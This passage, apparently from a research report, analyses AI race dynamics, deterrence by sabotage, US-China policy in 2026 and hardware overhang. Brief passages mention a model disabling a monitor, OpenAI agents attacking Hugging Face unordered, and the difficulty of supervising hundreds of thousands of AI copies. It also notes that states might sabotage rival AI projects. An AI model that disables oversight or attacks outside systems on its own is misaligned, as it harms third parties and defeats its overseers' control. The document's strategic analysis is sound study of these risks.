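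Hostility also makes agreements harder to check. Inspectors who confirm that a country is not training a forbidden model may learn how its permitted models work, or which data centers would be easiest to attack. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

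If countries hide their AI programs from one another, they also hide accidents that could serve as warnings. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed scores of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military cause until 1992. An AI laboratory that caught its model disabling a monitor might also keep quiet, and a laboratory in another country could then make the same mistake.

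Finally, a country that expects a rival's next AI system to bring a lasting military advantage has reason to sabotage or attack the project before the system is ready. Either could start a war, even if the system would have worked as its developers intended.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analyzed in a 1978 article. When one country tries to make itself safer, others may feel threatened and respond in ways that leave everyone worse off, even if no country wants domination. A government might speed up AI research only to avoid depending on a rival, but the rival cannot be sure of that and sees itself falling behind.

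Gan describes the dilemma as a game in which two countries each choose whether to pause AI development or continue. With illustrative values, each country's payoff is:

| | The other country pauses | The other country continues |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **It continues** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country gets a higher payoff by continuing development, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. The payoffs assume a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both pause, 20 percent if one continues and 40 percent if both do. They also include development costs and the value that each country places on survival and on strategic control. Gan chose these numbers for the example and did not estimate them from evidence.

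Inspections can deter cheating even if they are far from perfect. If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts its own program and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying gives 2.5, so it is the better choice if the chance of detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. At that detection rate, however, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, which is a serious weakness if one success could be catastrophic. Inspectors also have to find the violation early enough for the other country to respond, which becomes harder as computing power grows during a pause.

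Deterrence also depends on a believable threat to restart. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a race between the two countries carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the game, so a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. Its threat to restart would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous.

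### How states choose between speed and safety

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to two states that are developing a dangerous military technology. As before, a state's performance is its ability minus the precautions it takes, but the better performer no longer wins every time. If a state leads its rival's performance by d, its chance of winning is

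1/(1 + exp(−m·d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. Suppose two equal states start with an even chance, and one cuts its safety level by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises to about 52 percent if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and over 99 percent if m is 50.

The model gives a simple result when both states know that they are equally able. If one lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by m·ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, where e is the enmity between the states, so the expected gain is m·ε·s·e/4. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the half of cases where that state wins, or ε/2. These balance when

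s = 2/(m·e),

and both states take full precautions if this is 1 or more. With enmity at 0.9, the probability of disaster is zero when m is 2, about 56 percent when m is 5 and about 78 percent when m is 10. Because m and e are multiplied together, halving the enmity makes the states as careful as halving the decisiveness would.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists learned what building one would require. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much more confident that the bomb would work. The United States then greatly increased spending on it and went ahead with the first test despite Teller's fears.

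As in the earlier model, openness can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the states turn out to be. In one set of simulations, with enmity set at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of secrecy. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. The American arsenal still grew to more than 1,000 by 1965. But openness can also speed up a close race. The United States had treated its satellite program as a low priority, but it launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union launched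 Sputnik in October 1957.

These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues selected them as illustrations and nobody measured how decisive either race was. For AI, the model suggests that the United States and China would benefit most from openness while the route to very powerful systems is still uncertain. The model leaves out another benefit of openness, that states can use what they learn to enforce an agreement.

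The state that loses an AI race could also lose control of its own system. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state takes fewer precautions when both contribute equally to the danger than when only the winner does, because its own care protects it less. If neither state knows its own ability or its rival's, and enmity is 0.9, precautions fall by up to 45 percent.

### Deterrence by sabotage

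In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of attack to keep states from racing to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw its rival approaching superintelligence could secretly corrupt the training, launch a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. If every major power expected this response, none would try to reach superintelligence alone. To make the arrangement more stable, the paper recommends that states agree on how a conflict would escalate, build data centers far from cities and give rivals some view of what happens inside them.

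Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone endorses it, and policy can only make it more orderly.

Deterrence only works if each side knows what will provoke an attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the clear red lines that helped nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI usually improves in small steps, none of which marks the start of a bid for superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI also doubts that states could monitor such a red line or that their threats would be credible.

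Rivals would also have trouble telling how close a project was, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that doing so reliably is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show that its researchers have discovered a much better algorithm. A state could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. If a training run failed, its owners might not know whether to blame a rival or a software error.

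Barnett and Scher point out that the proposal also requires AI projects to have security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models but weak enough to let rival states observe and sabotage the projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this kind of arrangement as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium.

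Sabotage of nuclear programs has had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq moved its weapons effort into secret facilities. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Attacks like these can delay a program, but they also lead the target to hide its work.

The critics have stronger arguments against relying on MAIM than against its prediction that states will sabotage rival AI projects. Unclear red lines and poor visibility make deterrence unreliable, but they don't stop a frightened government from attacking, and may even make it more likely to attack by mistake.

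### Restraint against a racing rival

Some rules that make AI safer in a leading country can make the world more dangerous if its rival keeps racing. Gan illustrates this with a scenario in which the follower is six months behind the leader. About 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying or learning from the leader's work, and this source of progress disappears as the gap closes. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would therefore need twelve months to catch up rather than six.

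Gan compares several rules that the leading country might impose on itself, including a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a requirement to do AI research with older models. Ignoring the follower, the ceiling cuts the probability of catastrophe in the leading country from 75 to 65 percent, and the older-model rule cuts it to 68 percent. With the follower racing at full speed, both rules raise the worldwide probability:

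| Rule in the leading country | Worldwide risk | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Worldwide risk if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Twelve-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

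Some of the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. The ceiling and the older-model rule cause most of their delay near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most capable. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so the world spends longer with two very dangerous programs instead of one. The follower also accumulates safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Fixed limits on compute spread the delay over the whole takeoff, and the twelve-month pause comes at the beginning, before the follower's models are dangerous.

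This result depends on the assumption, used in the first three columns of percentages, that the first country to reach the end of the takeoff removes the danger from both programs, perhaps by stopping the other one. Gan calls this assumption substantive because nothing in the model brings it about. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the ceiling no longer raises the total and the older-model rule lowers it slightly. But the risk is then so high in every case that the leader's restraint alone achieves little.

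The follower in this scenario also never responds to the leader, either by slowing down too or by speeding up because it sees an opportunity. The other inputs, including the six-month lag and the 75 percent domestic risk, are assumptions. If the scenario is roughly right, it counts against the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late in the takeoff, unless the rival slows down too.

A leading country can reduce risk more by making the follower safer than by tightening its own rules. Suppose capability research is limited to 7.7 percent of compute and safety research to 25 percent, and the danger lasts until both countries finish. The worldwide risk is 90 percent if the follower learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate, but 51 percent if it learns at the full rate. If the follower kept its slower research program but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress,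 the risk would fall to 35 percent. The leader could therefore have a selfish reason to give safety research to its rival, as long as the research didn't also help the rival build more powerful AI.

### Governments that fail at home

A government can also fail to control AI for domestic reasons. It may act too slowly, serve the companies it should regulate, or abandon its rules before they have much effect.

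Legislation can easily take two years. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow 64-fold in that time, and lawmakers would have written their bill for much weaker systems. In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to control the remote use of American AI chips, because existing export rules covered only physical shipments. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the House passed it, while senators were still pursuing their own bills in November 2026.

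Government departments can be slow too. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has defended its compliance. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had favored putting the company on a trade blacklist but Commerce had not done so, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

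Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they put its interests before the public's. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which President Donald Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, gives reason to suspect this. NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies can therefore stop complying if compliance becomes expensive.

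A voluntary accord doesn't prove that the industry has captured its regulators. Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation almost three weeks before the accord. The company may have wanted to bind its competitors as well as itself, or to replace stricter state laws with a milder national one. The accord could also prepare the way for legislation, because outside auditors would learn what a workable rule should require.

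The Megaspeed case is just as hard to interpret. Singh notes in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. But Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Industry pressure, diplomatic caution or incompetence could each have caused the delay.

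Even good rules become less useful when governments reverse or delay them. Under President Joe Biden, the Commerce Department adopted worldwide chip controls called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In July, the European Union also postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Governments sometimes have good reasons to change or delay a rule, but companies that expect a reversal have less reason to prepare.

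Governments have less reason to trust an agreement with a country whose next administration might drop it. Gan describes Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The agreement would have to outlast the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a 20 percent chance of producing a president who withdrew, the agreement would have a 64 percent chance of surviving both.

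American states have passed some of the AI rules that Congress has not. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers must register from November 2026. Few large AI companies could realistically leave either state's market. But in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Even if these laws survive, a state cannot negotiate with China or inspect a foreign data center.

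Dysfunctional government can occasionally slow AI development. A divided government would struggle to merge the leading AI companies or run a crash program against a rival. In the United States, though, private companies already have the money and motive to race without the government's help.

### The United States and China in 2026

The two leading AI powers now cooperate in limited ways while restrictions between them grow. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the countries also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

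The channel could be valuable even without an agreement to slow down. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI ordering it. If runaway American agents attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate act by the US government. A quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation. But a government might not use the channel if explaining an accident meant revealing a secret AI program.

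On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on China's access to American AI chips through data centers in other countries. Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad that they could not legally buy at home. According to the National Law Review, suppliers will need a license if they know their chips are going to a foreign data center that rents a company based in China more than the processing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first appeared in 2022. Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand will also require licenses, with an exception for American data-center operators.

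The Business Times reported that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Chinese leaders. He was due to see Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the National Law Review expected the rule to take effect. The restrictions might strengthen his bargaining position, but they also give China another reason to doubt that the United States wants to cooperate.

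American policy was divided. The Commerce Department was responsible for issuing the rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Trump said the two departments disagreed over whether to be friendly with China and called both views acceptable. This would do little to help a rival judge American intentions.

On 19 November, Trump rejected global rules for AI, while Xi called for cooperation. The United States and China also reportedly agreed that people should stay in charge of military decisions. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises could reduce the danger of accidental war, but they do not limit the capabilities of future AI models.

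G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at a Trump-owned resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). AiF's *Trump Said Xi Jinping Will Attend the G20 Summit in Miami* (2026) reports that Trump has said Xi plans to attend. This would give the two leaders another chance to talk, but the summit's official themes do not suggest limits on AI. TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* (2025) quotes Trump as promising to focus on affordable energy, new technologies and removing "burdensome regulations".

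### Arms control between enemies

Hostile states have agreed to control dangerous technologies before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons during the Cold War, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gan notes that these agreements had terms the parties could check. Agreement also tends to be easier when few countries are needed and they share a large interest in success, as might be the case for the United States and China.

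The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent. It banned an entire class of weapons but had no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons program after signing. AI resembles both cases, because inspectors can measure the chips and electricity used to train a frontier model, but researchers can easily hide a new algorithm or a small experiment. The history of arms control therefore supports an agreement on large data centers more than it supports a ban on AI research in general.

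The two governments have not yet come close to either. Newsbomb's *Why the Trump–Xi Summit May Be More Spectacle Than Substance* reports that before the September summit, CNN expected no AI agreement comparable to the nuclear treaties of the 1980s. One reason was that Chinese diplomats usually settle the substance of an agreement before their leader arrives. The talks now under way could do some of that preparation.

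### Talk of a race

Politicians and companies can make an AI race more dangerous by how they talk about it. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states cut precautions when they believe that a small lead will decide the outcome, even if the belief is wrong. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles helped cause the American buildup he had hoped to discourage. An AI company that wants government money or relief from regulation could gain by exaggerating how close the race with China is.

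But the competition is more than political rhetoric. Chinese companies have built models only months behind the American frontier, and both governments treat advanced chips as a matter of national security, so denying that a race exists would not make either side feel safer.

It is also hard to tell hype from an accurate warning. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues used excitement about large language models as an example of possible hype, citing surveys of experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Many of those experts have since brought their forecasts forward. A government could be misled as badly by discounting every claim of rapid progress as by believing them all. Independent measurements of what both countries' models can do would help more than a change in tone, though they could speed up the race if they showed the two sides were almost level.

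### What a lead can buy

Some people favor a firm American lead because it would allow the United States to slow down safely. Gan's scenario partly supports this argument, because the six-month lead makes the twelve-month pause possible. If the leader also halved the rate at which the follower learned from its work, the leader could pause for about fifteen months, and the worldwide risk would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Like those in the earlier table, these figures assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from both programs.

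Chip controls can extend a lead, but their effect may be modest. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. If the November rule removed all of this capacity and China found no replacement, Chinese companies' own research would slow by about 13 percent in Gan's model, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute. This would add less than a month to the time the follower needed to catch up.

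A larger lead can also frighten a rival into taking more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when hostility is moderate, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But in describing this line of research, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a wider gap makes a race more dangerous when hostility is high. A state that considers defeat intolerable may gamble on an unsafe system because it expects to lose otherwise.

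The value of a lead therefore depends on how the leader gets it and what the rival expects next. If the United States stays ahead by protecting its algorithms, and offers China a share in the benefits of advanced AI, it may gain time without making defeat look much worse to China. If the United States relies on restrictions that China sees as an attempt to keep China permanently weak, it may gain a few weeks and face an opponent more willing to cut corners or sabotage American projects.

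## Hardware overhang and sudden scaling

Christiano's last condition is a large hardware overhang, meaning that a developer could suddenly do much more with chips that already exist. A company that finds better software, gets permission or changes its mind could then scale up AI within days, instead of spending years buying chips and building data centers in view of rivals and regulators.

### What counts as an overhang

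Researchers have used the term in several ways. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom described a "computing overhang", a scenario in which computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves extremely hard to write. When somebody writes it, a huge amount of cheap computing power is available to run it. People could copy the AI across this hardware until AIs outnumbered humans, and the copies might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

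AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when somebody develops the software. This definition doesn't require the hardware to have been available for long. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes first and the hardware to run it is still very expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a while. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020) calls this a "hardware underhang". A project that built AGI under those conditions could not instantly copy it to many other devices or quickly produce an improved version.

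Other researchers use "overhang" to mean how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Some also distinguish a pre-AGI overhang from a post-AGI one. In a pre-AGI overhang, developers find an algorithm good enough for AGI before they have scaled training up as far as they could. A post-AGI overhang is how much more capability better algorithms could get out of the compute that trained the first AGI.

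People sometimes use "hardware overhang" to mean only that the world has enough hardware for human-level AI. This definition is hard to apply because the amount of hardware needed depends on the algorithm, and a good enough algorithm might need very little.

The definitions would lead to different conclusions if all of a company's chips were busy, half of them serving customers, when its researchers discovered an algorithm that would produce AGI from a training run of ordinary size.

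| What "overhang" means | Does this company have one? |
|---|---|
| Cheap computing power is waiting for the software | No, because the chips are busy and expensive |
| Enough hardware exists to run many copies | Yes, if the company can take chips away from customers and each copy needs few of them |
| The largest training runs could quickly grow | Yes, if the chips serving customers are suitable for training and well enough connected |
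| The algorithm for AGI arrives before training reaches its largest feasible size | Yes, because the company could have done a larger run |
| Better algorithms could get much more out of the first AGI's compute | Nobody can tell yet |

The danger Christiano had in mind is much the same whether the chips are idle or busy with work their owner can drop, since either would let AI scale up suddenly. The rough definition given with his list covers both cases.

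### From one system to a workforce

Training a large model takes much more computing than running it, so the chips that trained the first AGI could immediately run many copies. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, the chips perform about 6 operations per parameter, 2 to predict the token and 4 to work out how to adjust the model. Running the model takes only the first 2, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses the same figure. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, these calculations include only the active ones.

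Suppose a cluster trains a model with N parameters on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same number of operations could generate

(6 × N × 20 trillion) / (2 × N) = 60 trillion tokens.

N cancels out, so the result is the same for a larger model on a proportionally larger cluster. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster would generate about 7 million tokens a second, enough to run roughly 700,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

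Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day. Because the copies would also work through the night, they would process as many tokens each day as 2.5 million people.

However, an AI may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. In METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the cluster would do the work of 75,000 to 750,000 people. Even the lower number is more than seven times the roughly 10,000 people that Epoch AI thought frontier laboratories employed in total.

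Several things could reduce the number of copies. To write a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory. One read can serve many copies at once, but the chip must read each copy's context, the text that copy is working with, separately. When contexts are long, memory speed usually limits the chip more than arithmetic speed does. Epoch AI assumed that chips running models achieve only 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed. If the cluster reached 30 percent of its peak during training but only 10 percent when running the model, the number of copies would fall from 700,000 to about 230,000.

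The number of copies also falls if much of the training was spent generating text, as in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at each task. Suppose the model generated all 20 trillion tokens itself, and this took 80 of the 100 days. The cluster can generate only 25 trillion tokens in 100 days, enough for about 290,000 copies. This reduction overlaps with the one for memory, because slow generation is one reason the 20 trillion tokens would take so long.

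A larger reduction is possible if the first AGI needs a lot of compute for each problem. If it had to try everything a hundred times and keep the best attempt, the cluster could do the work of only 7,000 copies, which would be close to Kokotajlo's underhang.

But the cluster in the example is small. It produces 0.6 trillion tokens a day, whereas Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion a day in 2025. That equals the output of about 22 million copies, each writing 10 tokens a second. Epoch AI converted this into about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. The size of the workforce is very uncertain, but most of these estimates are far larger than the number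 of people now doing AI research.

The hardware overhang Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe depends on the software arriving long after the hardware. Prosaic AGI would create an overhang even without that delay, because the cluster used to train it would already be available to run it.

A sudden workforce of this kind would be dangerous partly because all the copies would have the same parameters, so a hidden defect in one would be in all of them. People would also struggle to supervise them. Reading everything that 700,000 copies wrote would take more than a million people working day and night at 250 words a minute. The company would have to leave most of the monitoring to other AI systems or read only a small sample.

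If the copies did AI research, they could also shorten the takeoff, though by less than one might expect from their number. Their experiments would need chips too, so a cluster that set aside half its capacity for experiments could run only 350,000 copies. Those copies would still have to wait for results.

### From a small trial to a very large run

An overhang would also let a developer go straight from a small trial model to a far larger one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A company with one million could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it could combine those runs into one, it could train a model with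 dozens of times as much compute as GPT-4.

Companies use much of this capacity for research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models, a pattern Epoch AI also sees at other laboratories.

Suppose a company with OpenAI's compute tests a new algorithm on 1 percent of its chips, and the result is much better than anyone expected. If the company stopped all other research, it could repeat the run with 50 times as much compute. Training compute for frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a 50-fold increase would normally take about two and a half years, and developers would probably test and release several models in that time. The sudden jump would skip those intermediate models, so the plan to have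 each aligned model supervise a slightly more capable successor would fail.

With abundant hardware, developers also need to understand less about what they are building. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that more hardware makes brute-force methods more likely, which probably increases the danger.

A jump like this requires that nobody used the hardware earlier. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of another chapter of the book, one commenter found that surprising, because if hardware is cheap and can partly substitute for good software, developers should already be using a lot of it before they reach human-level AI. Another commenter thought the hardware overhang had probably been used up already, and that such an overhang could happen only once.

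Someone might also have scaled up a slightly worse version of the algorithm a little earlier, giving everyone a warning. This would not happen if the algorithm barely worked until researchers found one last idea. That idea would then cause the jump, but the overhang would still make it larger.

Developers have their own reasons to take intermediate steps. A failed run on every available chip would waste months of research, and Epoch AI notes that it is useful to know how well an algorithm scales before committing far more compute to it. But these steps could be short. A company that feared a rival had found the same algorithm might spend a week on a medium-sized test, then start the large run without studying the medium-sized model.

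The chips also have to work together. OpenAI and Anthropic use computing power at many sites, and chips that can serve customers separately may be too far apart to train one model efficiently. But Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents that summer, and in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million in 2026. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the completed site will have 1.8 million and will have cost $58 billion.

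### Defecting without building anything

A defector that had to build new data centers would be easy to see. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) relies on satellite images, permits, company statements and sometimes thermal images. Researchers can estimate how much power the chips inside a building could draw by looking at the cooling equipment outside. In November 2026, the largest site by this measure was New Carlisle, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts used by the city of San Diego.

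These methods work well for detecting construction but show little about how finished data centers are used. A company can divide a data center's chips among many users and tasks. If it moved half of them from serving customers to training a new model, the cooling equipment would look the same from above. Other states might not learn of the change until they saw what the model could do.

Customers would notice slow or missing service and complain. Anthropic and OpenAI also rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which could in principle see a large change in how their chips were being used. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An inspector with the cooperation of these five companies could therefore monitor most of that compute. But Google and Meta also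 develop frontier models, so they would be reporting on themselves.

Redirecting compute to research would speed up a defector's research by less than the increase in compute. If a company that used half its chips for research moved the other half over, it would double its research compute, but under the square-root rule in Gan's model, its research would be only about 41 percent faster. Redirecting chips would have a larger effect on the size of its biggest training run or the number of AI copies it could run, since both grow in proportion to the chips.

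Chinese developers currently have less computing capacity to redirect at any one site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### The shortage of compute in 2026

There is no overhang of cheap, unused chips in 2026. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reports that the price of renting them had risen by about 30 percent that year. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and was consuming most of the large cloud companies' operating profits.

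AI developers are sharply increasing their spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before.

A sudden increase in chip production is unlikely because AI already uses so much of the most advanced capacity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, and most new AI chips use its N3 manufacturing process. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI accounts for just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and could reach 86 percent in 2027. SemiAnalysis does not expect TSMC to meet demand fully for at least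 two years.

The tightest constraints in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI found that four companies that design AI chips used over 90 percent of each that year, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production, a broader category than N3. Extra processors would have been of little use without more memory and packaging.

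Some chip production could still move from phones to AI. According to SemiAnalysis, a quarter of the N3 capacity now making smartphone chips could instead produce about 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's latest ones. The Google chips would add roughly 3.5 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. The switch would take months, because factories make the processors roughly 16 weeks before the finished chips ship. Memory would also still be scarce.

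Scaling up further takes much longer. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long developers have to wait at different levels of investment:

| How a developer gets more compute | Approximate investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
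| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors also prefer to see whether one expansion pays off before they finance the next. Epoch AI concluded that a trillion-dollar cluster would more likely arrive around 2035 than around 2030, the date implied by the existing trend. It acknowledged that the waits could be shorter, since xAI completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

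The slowdown Epoch AI predicted had not shown up in the leading companies' budgets by late 2026. When Epoch AI made the forecast, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Even this growth is steady enough for outsiders to follow, and it does not allow a tenfold increase in a week.

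### Compute that developers could redirect

Shortage does not prevent a sudden increase in one kind of AI work if the owners of the chips are willing to give up another. The compute available for this is large. Companies had sold AI chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were operating. The five leading American developers used about 6.1 million between them:

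| Developer | H100-equivalents in December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The rest of the chips ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image generators, scientific software and the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. A frontier developer can rent these chips if it pays enough.

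In 2026, Anthropic arranged to increase its compute without new buildings. By May, it had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equaled a quarter of the compute Anthropic had used at the end of 2025. Meta could make a similar increase in its frontier AI compute by reassigning chips it already has. Outside estimates suggested that in mid-2025 it divided its AI chips about equally between frontier AI and content recommendation, and Epoch AI thinks it may since have moved many more to frontier AI.

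A developer could scale up training fastest by using the chips that serve its own customers, but this would be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026. Cutting off all its customers for a 100-day training run would have cost it about $12 billion in sales, and many would have left for a competitor. That is a strong reason not to do it for an ordinary new model, but a weaker one if the company believes that the run will produce AGI or that a rival is about to get there first.

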